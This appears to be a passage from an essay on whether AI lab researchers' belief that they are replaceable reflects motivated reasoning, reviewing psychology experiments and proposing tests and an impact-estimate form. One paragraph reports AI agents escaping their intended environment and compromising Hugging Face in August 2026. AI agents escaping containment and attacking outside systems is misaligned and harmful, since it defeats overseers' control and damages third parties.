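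These results could also mean that participants pretended to be bad at sums, without deceiving themselves. The abstract of *Motivated Errors* describes the results as consistent with people "acting confused". The experiments had 5,432 participants. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every reported number from the original data and code, but they couldn't fully check how robust the findings are because some of the data on individual participants were missing.

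### Auditors and doctors

Professionals have training, reputations and rules that students in a laboratory lack. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments, people who worked in finance and law were somewhat more scrupulous than the general sample. When the choice was free, 55 per cent of them asked to see the clue before learning their commission, compared with 45 per cent of the general sample. Nearly half of the professionals still asked to learn their commission first.

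Auditors have a conflict of interest because they are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied the psychology of this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). They gave participants the same information about a company and asked them to judge its value while playing a role on one side of a sale. Participants' judgements leaned towards their own side, even in private and with a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed what they were saying.

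Bazerman and Moore's earlier paper with George Loewenstein, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 per cent more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules than auditors who imagined working for someone outside it. No client was paying either group for its answers, so imagining a side was enough to change how experienced auditors read the same documents.

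Research on doctors involves real payments and patients, but it is harder to interpret. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared American doctors' prescriptions with the payments they received from drug companies. Doctors who had accepted a single meal, typically worth less than $20, had 18 per cent higher odds of prescribing the promoted cholesterol drug instead of a rival. For the promoted antidepressant, the odds were more than twice as high. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing. In 30, every analysis found that payments were associated with more prescribing of the company's drugs or of expensive ones. The other six had mixed results.

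Companies may buy lunch for doctors who already like their drugs. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) had a better comparison, because 19 American teaching hospitals had restricted visits by sales representatives. The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions there fell by 1.67 percentage points, from about 19 per cent, compared with similar doctors elsewhere. Even this doesn't establish motivated reasoning, because sales representatives also provide information, and a doctor who prescribes a drug she has recently heard about may be making an ordinary error of memory.

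Two studies of trainee doctors deal more directly with how professionals see themselves. In a survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001), 61 per cent said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent thought the same of other doctors. In a randomised trial, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2010) asked 301 trainees whether accepting gifts from industry was acceptable. About 22 per cent of those asked only this question said it was. The figure was 48 per cent among trainees who first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, and 60 per cent among those who also read a suggestion that such hardships might justify accepting gifts.

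Kunda's account would predict the last result, since people who lack a justification can use one that someone gives them. At an AI lab, newcomers can adopt the replacement excuse from colleagues who already use it. Like the doctors and auditors, AI researchers have technical training and make ambiguous judgements in an industry that pays them well. The comparison is weaker in that doctors and auditors were judging questions in their own field, while AI researchers have no professional training in estimating their effect on the world.

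### Does intelligence protect people?

Kunda reviewed experiments in which people expected to defend their judgements to others. They usually thought harder and made fewer errors, but in some experiments only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to defend their judgements. Wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method and can see that it applies. Some errors, including hindsight bias (the feeling that one knew all along how things would turn out), persisted however much people wanted to be right.

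Technical skill should therefore help Hanna, because she can follow the formula 1 − r·s and see why counting only her own desk is a mistake. But the same skill makes her better at defending a conclusion she likes. She may point to a chip delay to argue that her work changes nothing, without asking whether her own work is holding up the chips.

Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers. When the numbers were about a skin cream, people who were good at maths were more likely to read them correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, being good at maths helped mainly if the correct answer suited the person's politics. Replications have had mixed results, so it's safer to conclude that skill doesn't always prevent bias than that it makes bias worse.

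### What a lab researcher has at stake

The commission experiments are the closest match for salary and equity, though a lab's stock awards are far larger than an adviser's commission. Larger stakes don't necessarily produce larger distortions, because people may also check their reasoning more carefully when a lot depends on it. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments, only 13 per cent of advisers wanted to see the commission first when the experimenters made it less valuable, but raising it above the usual level didn't produce a matching increase in the share who did.

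Shares also differ from a commission because they pay off only if the company does well. They give Hanna an incentive to believe that her lab's success would be good for the world, but little incentive to believe that her own work adds nothing to it.

Friendship and loyalty can also bias people's judgement. The results from auditors who only imagined having a client are good evidence that being on a side can bias people without any payment, and Hanna's ties to her side are much stronger. She eats with her colleagues and may have to tell them why she is leaving. None of these experiments offered participants status, which often gives a researcher a reason to exaggerate her contribution instead.

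None of them tested the effect of fascination with the work either. The best-known account of it comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Someone in this state of mind can put off the question of her impact without holding a false belief about it.

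In most of the experiments, people had a good opinion of themselves to protect. Participants who cared only about money didn't need the option of leaving the button unpressed, because they could take the $6 openly, as about a quarter did. The others seem to have wanted both the extra dollar and a clear conscience. Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation of why he kept feeling good about his research. But the students were protecting themselves from the thought that they had been a little mean to a stranger. Hanna would have to accept that she is helping to cause a possible catastrophe, and nobody can ethically run an experiment in which people face a thought like that for real. She might defend herself against it much harder than the students did, or find it too serious to explain away.

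Most of the experiments offered people only one convenient belief or excuse, but a lab researcher has several. Hanna could keep her job and her self-respect by deciding that the danger is small, that her lab does more good than harm, or that she personally changes nothing, and she needs to find only one of these convincing. Self-interest may therefore explain why so many people at AI labs hold some comforting belief about their work, but it doesn't predict that they will underestimate their own impact.

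## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from ordinary error?

Experiments can show that self-interest biases people's judgement without showing that it has biased Hanna's. When she says "It would happen without me", she could be believing what she wants to believe, making an honest mistake, or right. Giving her a good argument for the opposite view and seeing how she responds is a less effective way to find out than one might expect.

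Suppose Hanna and an outsider, Petra, both hear a stranger say that one engineer's resignation delayed a model by two months. Hanna has watched colleagues leave without visible harm, so she starts out 95 per cent sure that engineers are easy to replace. Petra is 50 per cent sure. Both give the stranger a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable stranger would tell this story if engineers are hard to replace and not otherwise, while an unreliable one would tell it half the time whatever the truth. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, Petra should still give the stranger a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, but Hanna should lower her estimate to 9 per cent. Hanna has reasoned as well as Petra, though she appears to be dismissing a witness she doesn't like, and neither of them has anything to gain in this example.

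Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the same problem undermines two of the most common experiments on political bias. In one, people read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their politics or doesn't. In the other, the information stays the same while the experimenters change which party endorses it. Both designs change what people would like to believe, but they also change other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the information fits what people already thought. *Reasoning about climate change*, a paper on the same difficulty, therefore does not count an effect of political identity as positive evidence of a political motive if the effect vanishes after researchers allow for prior beliefs.

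People can also criticise evidence and still change their beliefs in response to it. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They criticised the research more than other readers did, but still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. If Hanna criticises an essay about her impact, we should check whether she changed her estimate of that impact before calling her closed-minded.

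Some experiments isolate the motive. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change. For each question, they gave an answer that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the truth was higher or lower than their answer, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they thought higher and lower were equally likely, the message gave them no information about the source. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Thaler got the same result from a new sample a year later.

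Tyler Hubeny and colleagues controlled for prior knowledge by inventing teams. They gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* People accepted claims that flattered their own team more readily than claims that flattered the other, although they had belonged to it for only a few minutes. *The Heart Trumps the Head*, a study of the 2016 American presidential election, found that people gave more weight to information that pointed to the result they wanted, whether or not they had expected that result.

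So wishes can affect beliefs separately from prior knowledge, and a careful experimenter can detect this. But these experiments were about politics and trivia. They worked because the experimenters knew the right answers or had set the reliability of the evidence themselves, whereas nobody knows how reliable a colleague's opinion is about how replaceable a researcher is.

### An accusation that fits everyone

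A critic who says that Hanna believes what her salary requires has found a motive, which is rarely difficult. But a critic who would have explained the opposite belief the same way has learned nothing about why a person holds this one. Believing that her impact is small protects Hanna's conscience, and believing that it is large flatters her. Similarly, if the heads of AI companies played down the danger of AI, people would say they were protecting their product. When they warn about it while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI faster, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes.

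The labs' critics have interests too. Someone who works for a non-profit that warns of extinction could lose donors, colleagues and a job by saying the danger is small. An academic may have built a reputation on doubting the companies' promises. People who turned down a job at a lab have an especially strong motive to believe the job does harm, because otherwise they gave up a lot of money for nothing.

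Lab employees arguably have more money at stake than their critics. Few non-profits can match stock awards averaging $1.5 million per employee, and some critics could earn more by changing sides. This is a fair reason to check the lab employee's reasoning first, but not a measure of how biased that reasoning is. Larger stakes don't reliably produce larger distortions, and the approval of friends may matter more than money to both sides.

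An accusation of motivated reasoning is useful only if it implies something that could turn out to be false. If Hanna's belief follows her interests, it should change when her interests change and the facts stay the same. Researchers could look for this in six ways, none of them conclusive.

### A stranger in the same post

Suppose Hanna, an engineer at an AI lab, is asked how much her lab would lose if she left, and then how much another lab would lose if an engineer she has never met left the same job there. If she is making an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting how long the job would stay vacant, she should make it in both answers. If she is protecting herself, we would expect her to say that she is easier to replace than the stranger.

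If anything, the tendency to overclaim should make a researcher see her own work as more important than a stranger's. If she still thought herself easier to replace than the stranger, her judgment would go against that tendency and need another explanation. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers both how replaceable they are and how replaceable a stranger is.

Even if Hanna gave the same answer about the stranger as about herself, that wouldn't rule out motivated reasoning. She knows the stranger's job is the same as hers, so she might excuse the stranger to avoid condemning herself. It would be better to ask her about a chemist at a cigarette company whose post has as many applicants and would take as long to fill.

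Answers can also differ innocently, because a researcher knows more about her own job than about a stranger's. Hanna knows that the colleague at the next desk already understands her code, but she doesn't know who sits next to the stranger. Researchers could reduce this problem by judging a description of a job without knowing that it is their own. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, that used a similar method. Some participants judged the quality of a piece of politically relevant research before they knew whether they would like its results, which gave the experimenters an impartial benchmark. Among participants who did know the results, preferences and prior beliefs each biased the evaluation.

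### Safety work and capabilities work

A researcher who wants credit without blame would find it convenient to believe that safety researchers are hard to replace and capabilities researchers are easy to replace. An ordinary error, such as assuming that someone else would fill the job of any researcher who left, should lower estimates of both groups' contributions alike.

The reader who answered Remmelt Ellen treated capabilities jobs as easy to fill, and Joe Carlsmith, also in print, treated his own job as hard to fill. Each may be right, but the two views together are convenient for lab researchers, and nobody has counted how many of them hold both.

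Safety specialists may really be scarcer. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. If there are only a few hundred, a lab that loses one could struggle to find another. But a headcount measures how many posts the companies pay for, and each post could have twenty good applicants. Capabilities researchers are scarce as well. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, told 80,000 Hours that the companies offer packages of $100 million because so few people have this much influence over the technology. A researcher who mentions scarcity only when talking about safety work leaves out this evidence about capabilities work.

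If Hanna does show the asymmetry, motivated reasoning becomes more likely. Suppose a critic starts with even odds between motivated reasoning and ordinary error, and expects to see the asymmetry in 60 per cent of researchers who are protecting themselves and in 30 per cent of those who aren't, because some of them will have noticed a real shortage of safety specialists. (These numbers are invented.) The asymmetry is then twice as likely under motivated reasoning, so the odds become two to one, or a probability of 67 per cent. That leaves one chance in three that Hanna made an ordinary error, which is far too high to call the result proof. A critic who started out thinking ordinary error was four times as likely should still think it twice as likely after seeing the asymmetry.

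If Hanna doesn't show the asymmetry, the probability of motivated reasoning should fall from 50 to 36 per cent, because 40 per cent of the self-protecting researchers and 70 per cent of the others wouldn't show it either. Critics who wouldn't lower their estimate in that case aren't justified in raising it if Hanna does show the asymmetry.

A single project with two effects would make a sharper test, because then scarcity can't be the explanation. Suppose Hanna finds a way to save memory. The lab uses it to train a bigger model, and the safety team uses it to run twice as many tests on the same chips. Both effects come from one person's discovery, so *r·s* is the same for the harm and the benefit. If Hanna tells her friend that somebody else would soon have found it, but takes full credit for the extra safety tests, she is applying the discount only where it helps her.

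### Shares and resignations

If Hanna's shares are shaping her belief, people with more to lose should hold the same belief more firmly, and her belief should weaken when she no longer has a stake. An ordinary error should persist after her shares vest.

The closest evidence is in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who used to. The interviews were about how AI might come to automate AI research, so they don't measure what researchers think about their own impact. Still, views often differed by employer. Most of the current lab staff saw a fairly clear path to automation, academics more often saw major obstacles, and the four former lab employees were divided.

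Self-interest could produce that pattern, and some participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate. Better evidence could also produce it. One participant attributed the difference to having seen from the inside how fast things had gone, and Axios notes that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them. Selection could produce it too, since participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Four former employees are too few to separate these explanations, and someone who leaves a lab loses both the salary and access to unreleased models.

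Resignations may be poor evidence of motivated reasoning, because people may leave when their views have already changed. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares, but his opinions seem to have come first, so they can't show how losing shares affects a person's beliefs. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He seems to be describing people who fail to act on their beliefs, which is different from holding false ones.

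Differences in financial stake that people didn't choose would be more informative. Two engineers may do the same job but hold shares of very different value because one joined six months earlier, before the price rose. A lab may also close a whole team, including its good performers. But early joiners may have been keener on the company from the start, and people with a lot of shares tend to be senior and harder to replace, so an honest estimate of their impact would be higher. If Hanna left and kept the same belief, it could still be biased, because a bias can persist after the financial incentive ends.

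### Before or after the offer

A belief that Hanna held before she had any prospect of working at a lab can't have been caused by the job. If she wrote on a student blog that individual engineers hardly matter, the post would be evidence that she already believed it then. Her memory of having believed it would be weaker evidence, since people are bad at remembering what they used to think.

However, the motive may start long before the offer, when someone first hopes for a lab job, perhaps at 22. A friend of Sun's on a doctoral programme at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs, and had shaped their dissertations to improve their chances. Sun has also met many young people who want a lab job because they fear that those without shares in AI will end up in a "permanent underclass".

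A belief that appears later may also be sensible. Hanna learned things at the lab that she couldn't have known as a student, including how quickly it fills its vacancies. Ideally, we would give two people exactly the same information and vary only whether they had a side to defend when they received it.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to tell the two apart by varying the order in which people learned about American ballot propositions. That order shouldn't affect what a rational person ends up believing. In the first experiment, people read reasons for and against a proposition and learned which party tended to support it. Whether they learned about the parties first or last made no difference. In the second, people were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after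 reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the beginning, the difference was nearly 12 per cent.

The 7 per cent may come merely from having to argue a case, but the extra five points seem to come from reading with a side in mind. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person, and that people engage in motivated reasoning mainly when they expect to argue.

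If that holds at AI labs, Hanna's salary may have affected her beliefs less than her friend's question about how she could reconcile the job with her fears. We would expect the strongest bias among people who regularly defend their lab to outsiders, and less among equally paid colleagues who are never asked to. Public statements by lab employees would then be unusually poor evidence of what their quieter colleagues think. But participants in the experiment spent only a few minutes on a ballot proposition, and nobody has tried it with a job offer.

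One could separate motivated reasoning from ordinary error fairly well by asking applicants how much difference the job would make, before a lab decides on them and again a year later, and comparing those who barely got an offer with those who barely missed one. The rejected applicants may be biased too, because a rejection is easier to bear if they believe the job wouldn't have made any difference.

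### Paying for accuracy

Hanna loses almost nothing by being wrong about her impact, but an experimenter could change that by offering her a prize for the right answer. The prize might make her estimate more accurate if she has been allowing herself a comfortable one, but it won't help if she lacks the knowledge to do better.

But a cash prize for accuracy can also make people more careful, and then they may catch an honest slip, such as treating three unlikely candidates as likely. The direction of the corrections would help distinguish carelessness from motivated reasoning. Careless people make mistakes in both directions, so a prize should shrink overestimates and underestimates alike. If it mainly removed the mistakes that had made people feel better, that would point to motivated reasoning.

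If instead the prize changes nothing, Hanna may be honestly mistaken, or, like some of Di Tella's allocators, she may have deceived herself so thoroughly that she is willing to bet on the result. Little and Nunnari's participants also shifted towards their assigned side when they could earn money by predicting how others would vote, though by less than when they described their own vote. Those are different questions, so the money may not explain the difference. If Hanna's estimate moves a great deal, she may never have believed the original one, and may have said "It would happen without me" just to get out of an awkward conversation.

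It is also unclear what the experimenter should pay for, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Hanna had resigned. A prize has to depend on something people can eventually check, such as how many days a vacancy lasts or whether a project slips after its leader goes. Hanna could predict all of those correctly and still be badly wrong about whether rival labs would have found the same savings. I don't know of anyone who has tried this at an AI company, and I would be surprised if a fifty-dollar prize did much to change a belief that helps somebody keep a million-dollar job. A prize would be more useful for exposing answers that people never really believed.

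### When the reason disappears

The best-known case of someone whose reason for doing the work disappeared is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 to work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he says he worked on the bomb only because he was afraid the Germans would make one.

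Rotblat described what happened next in an essay, *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could match that during a war. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked for permission to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail.

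Fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for many of his colleagues too, and Rotblat wanted to know why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb after they had tested it. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that the rest were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

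There is less self-deception in this case than one might think, even though the scientists' stated reason seems never to have been the real one. Those who stayed out of curiosity admitted it, as did those who feared for their careers. People who don't care how others use their work may be at fault, but they aren't fooling themselves about it. The ones who began to talk about Japan are the best candidates for motivated reasoning, since they found a new justification just when they needed one. But the war with Japan was real, and Germany's failure didn't end it. A person can have two good reasons for a job and mention only the more important one until it no longer applies.

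Rotblat himself didn't leave at the first opportunity. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he had seen early on that his presence wasn't really justified, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. That could have been a sensible precaution or a rationalization for keeping an absorbing job a few more months. He also had weaker ties to the project than most, since he was still a Polish citizen and meant to go home after the war. His example could hardly spread, because the intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover's spirals, in which one refusal encourages the next, depend on people hearing about the refusal.

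Researchers at AI labs still have their usual reason for working there, since rival companies are still racing. They also tend to have more than one reason. Sun describes them as thinking that the other companies will carry on anyway, that somebody who cares about safety could make the product better, and that they "might as well" get a financial stake in the future. If any one of these reasons no longer applied, they would still have the other two.

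OpenAI faced something like a partial test in August 2026, when its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he didn't think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September. So a bad enough event can stop some of the work for a while, but the pause is weak evidence of what individual researchers believe, because those who stopped were following a company decision.

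Hanna's reason for staying is that somebody else would fill her post if she left. If her lab froze hiring, that would no longer be true, and *r* would drop to nearly zero. She might then think seriously about leaving, or she might cite new medicines for the first time as a reason to stay. The second reaction would suggest motivated reasoning but not prove it, since she may have had the medicines in mind all along.

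It would help if people said in advance what would change their minds. Field and colleagues asked their participants what would change their minds about the automation of AI research, and 22 of the 25 interviews contain an answer, so AI researchers seem able to answer such questions. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have come close to answering a similar question about their own work by asking for an international way to slow down. If governments ever build it, we can find out how many of the signatories want to use it.

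### A study of lab staff

A single survey could combine several of these tests, and lab employees would probably answer it. AIWI, a group that studies how people at AI companies raise concerns, designed an anonymous survey for staff at six frontier labs, with controlled entry points to check that respondents work there. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about 14 per cent agreed to an interview of up to an hour. At that rate, 400 replies would require about 2,900 invitations, though a short questionnaire might need fewer.

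Four hundred people would be enough for a useful study. If the study split them at random into two halves, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between the halves. With 25 people, the difference would have to be about four times as large for the same chance of detecting it. The study can randomly split the same 400 people again for each question.

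All respondents would first describe their team's size, the skills their job requires, and how long similar vacancies have lasted. Half would then estimate how much of their own work the lab would lose in the year after they left. The other half would make the same estimate for those jobs without knowing who held them. A few hundred engineers from unrelated industries could do so too, since they have no reason to excuse people who work on AI.

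Next, everyone would read about the same memory-saving technique. Half would learn that a lab used it to train a more dangerous model, and half that a lab used it to run more safety tests. They would all estimate how soon somebody else would have found the technique. The two groups' estimates should match, because the technique is the same.

Thaler's method would fit the third part. Respondents would guess how many days research posts at AI labs stood empty last year, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Recruiters would have to supply the true figure. Respondents would then be told, by a source of unknown reliability, that the posts stood empty for longer than they had guessed, or for less time. "Longer" would be unwelcome to anyone who takes comfort in being easy to replace.

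But the message is welcome to anyone who wants a pay rise. The study could use this by first asking half the respondents about the harm AI might do and the other half about their next pay review. Of everything in the survey, this comes closest to testing whether Hanna's estimate would have changed if the opposite answer had served her interests.

| Comparison | If the error is ordinary | If the error is motivated |
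|---|---|---|
| Own post, or the same post as a stranger sees it | Similar estimates | Owners think the post is easier to refill |
| Same technique, with a harmful or a helpful use | Same estimates | Others would have found it sooner if the use was harmful |
| Vacancies longer or shorter than the guess | Equal trust in both messages | Less trust in "longer" |
| Questions about harm first, or about pay first | Similar estimates | Lower estimates of own impact after questions about harm |

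Every row has a weakness. Owners know things about their posts that don't fit in a description. Questions about a pay review may remind people of their achievements, and questions about harm may remind them of the rest of the industry, so the estimates could differ because of what people recalled rather than what they wished were true. Tappin and colleagues raised the same objection to the political experiments. Thaler's part is the most secure, but it covers only vacancies, which are one component of a person's impact.

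The study should also record when people joined, roughly how much they hold in unvested shares, and what would make them leave the lab. A second round a year later would reach some of them after they had left or their shares had vested.

Suppose three of the comparisons came out as motivated reasoning predicts, and each result was twice as likely under motivated reasoning as under ordinary error. If the results were independent, even odds would become eight to one in favor of motivated reasoning. But if respondents guessed the purpose of the survey and all adjusted their answers, three results might provide little more evidence than one. Nonresponse could also bias the results, because the researchers who don't reply could be the most uneasy at the lab or the least.

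If the study still finds a clear bias, that bias will be an average across the staff. The average could be the same whether a third of them have a strong bias or all of them have a mild one, so Hanna might have none.

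## What helps people judge their own impact better?

Suppose Hanna's lab tells its engineers that jobs like theirs stayed vacant for an average of three months last year. If Hanna had forgotten about vacancies, she will raise her estimate of what the lab would lose without her. But if she has a motive to keep that estimate low, she can accept the figure and decide her own job would be filled faster. Better information and arithmetic should correct an ordinary error, but correcting a motivated one may require changing what Hanna stands to gain from the answer or having someone else judge her impact. Psychologists have tested both kinds of remedy, though apparently never on AI researchers' estimates of their own impact.

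### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students tended to think better of the study that agreed with them, and finished more convinced than they began. Asking them to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared only among students who asked themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

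Urging Hanna to be honest with herself would therefore probably achieve little. She could instead take one piece of her evidence, such as a project that finished on time after its leader left, and ask what she would have concluded if it had finished five weeks late. If she would have attributed the delay to chance, she shouldn't give much weight to the on-time finish either.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case can help people even when they have a stake in the outcome. In a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff, pairs of students read the same documents about a lawsuit and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Of these pairs, 35 per cent failed to settle, compared with 4 per cent of pairs who had first read about self-serving bias and listed the weaknesses in their own case.

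A long list can backfire, though. Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to list either three or ten things they had contributed to a group project. Those who listed ten then claimed a smaller share of the work, presumably because they had struggled to think of so many. If Hanna tries to list ten reasons why she would be hard to replace, she may get stuck after four and conclude that she is easy to replace, so listing two or three would be safer.

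### Listing other people's contributions

The usual remedy for overclaiming is to have people think about their colleagues one at a time. Members of debate teams, business-school groups and academic projects claimed less credit after doing this (Savitsky, Van Boven and colleagues, 2005, *The unpacking effect in allocations of responsibility for group tasks*). Just naming the other people also reduces overclaiming, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the later research was done.

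In a study by Caruso's team, researchers estimated their share of the work on journal articles they had co-written. Among those who thought only about their own work, the claimed shares added up to an average of 140 per cent. Among those who first considered each co-author, the average was 123 per cent. Neither figure shows how much people exaggerated, because first and second authors, who probably did the most work, were the most likely to reply. The exercise also had a drawback, because among people who had considered their co-authors, those who claimed the most were the least keen to work with the group again.

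If Hanna already underestimates her impact, this exercise could make her underestimate it further. Thinking about 1,999 colleagues will make her share of the work look smaller, perhaps accurately, but it won't show her what those colleagues would fail to do without her. She needs to list instead who would cover her work while the post was empty, what they would put off to do it, and which job her replacement would leave. Kruger and Savitsky (2009), in *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility*, traced errors in both directions to people's habit of concentrating on themselves, so the right correction depends on what a person has been ignoring.

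### An estimate on one page

Breaking a hard question into parts often helps. In 1988 Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people estimated obscure quantities more accurately when they worked through smaller steps. But the choice of parts can bias the answer. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* reports three studies in which listing the components of a complex task sometimes changed people's estimates of how long it would take. The estimates rose when the listed components were unusually long and fell when they were unusually short. Similarly, Hanna would look important if a form covered only vacancies and slow starts, and superfluous if it covered only eager applicants.

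Her form should therefore ask about both and leave room for a range. Here is how she might fill it in. The values of r and s are within the range given earlier for a typical engineer, and the other guesses are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lab refills her post (r) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of her output the newcomer would deliver (s) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
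| Fraction of her work that depends on her (1 − r·s) | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| How far a year of her work moves her lab forward, allowing for computing power | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Share of this that rival labs would not have supplied anyway | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Added risk of catastrophe from a month's acceleration, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected deaths from a year of her work | 8 | 1,400 | 16,000 |

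The outer columns exaggerate Hanna's uncertainty, because her guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Still, the low column gives eight deaths, which few people would call no impact. She can also use the form to see which guesses to examine next. Moving r and s across their whole range changes the answer about sevenfold, while the guess about rivals changes it tenfold and the guess about risk thirtyfold. Hanna has been picturing someone else taking her job, which is one of the smaller uncertainties. She should also put the benefits of her work on the same page, with the same discount for being replaceable.

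A written estimate can give a researcher some of the feedback she normally lacks. When a colleague resigns, she can write down how long she expects the post to stay empty and how much the project will slip, then check. After a few departures, she should know whether she is usually too optimistic about vacancies.

None of this stops Hanna from writing down the low column and leaving it at that. She could defend every number in it.

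### Who is asking?

Researchers may choose the numbers in an impact estimate more carefully if they have to explain them to somebody, but this depends on who asks and when. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions. In an interview published by Government Executive in 2017, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

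People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for better arguments for what they did. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting where advertising agency staff judged an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led even these professionals to emphasize what their own constituency would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

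Hanna's friend is the wrong audience in nearly every respect. The friend obviously disapproves, and Hanna took the job years ago, so the friend's question mostly gives her practice at answering it. Her manager is no better, because at the annual review the manager would like to hear that Hanna is indispensable and that the lab does good.

Someone considering a lab job would do better to arrange, before she fills in the form, to show it to two or three people who know the industry and whose opinion of it she can't guess. These assessors could also fill in the form themselves from a description of the job. METR has already shown that a lab will let outsiders examine its rate of progress, so an outside estimate of how much the lab loses when people leave seems feasible. But the assessors would need to have no shares in a lab and no public record of attacking one, and there may not be many such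 people who also know enough.

### Admitting the conflict

Another common remedy is disclosure. A researcher might begin by saying, "I hold shares in the company, so discount this accordingly." *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. One participant saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with advice from another who had a closer look. Advisers who earned money for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

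The same researchers tested two reasons for this in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel that giving a warning entitles them to exaggerate. Only the second reason could apply to Hanna when she is persuading herself. After admitting that she is biased, she might feel that she has dealt with the problem and keep the same estimate.

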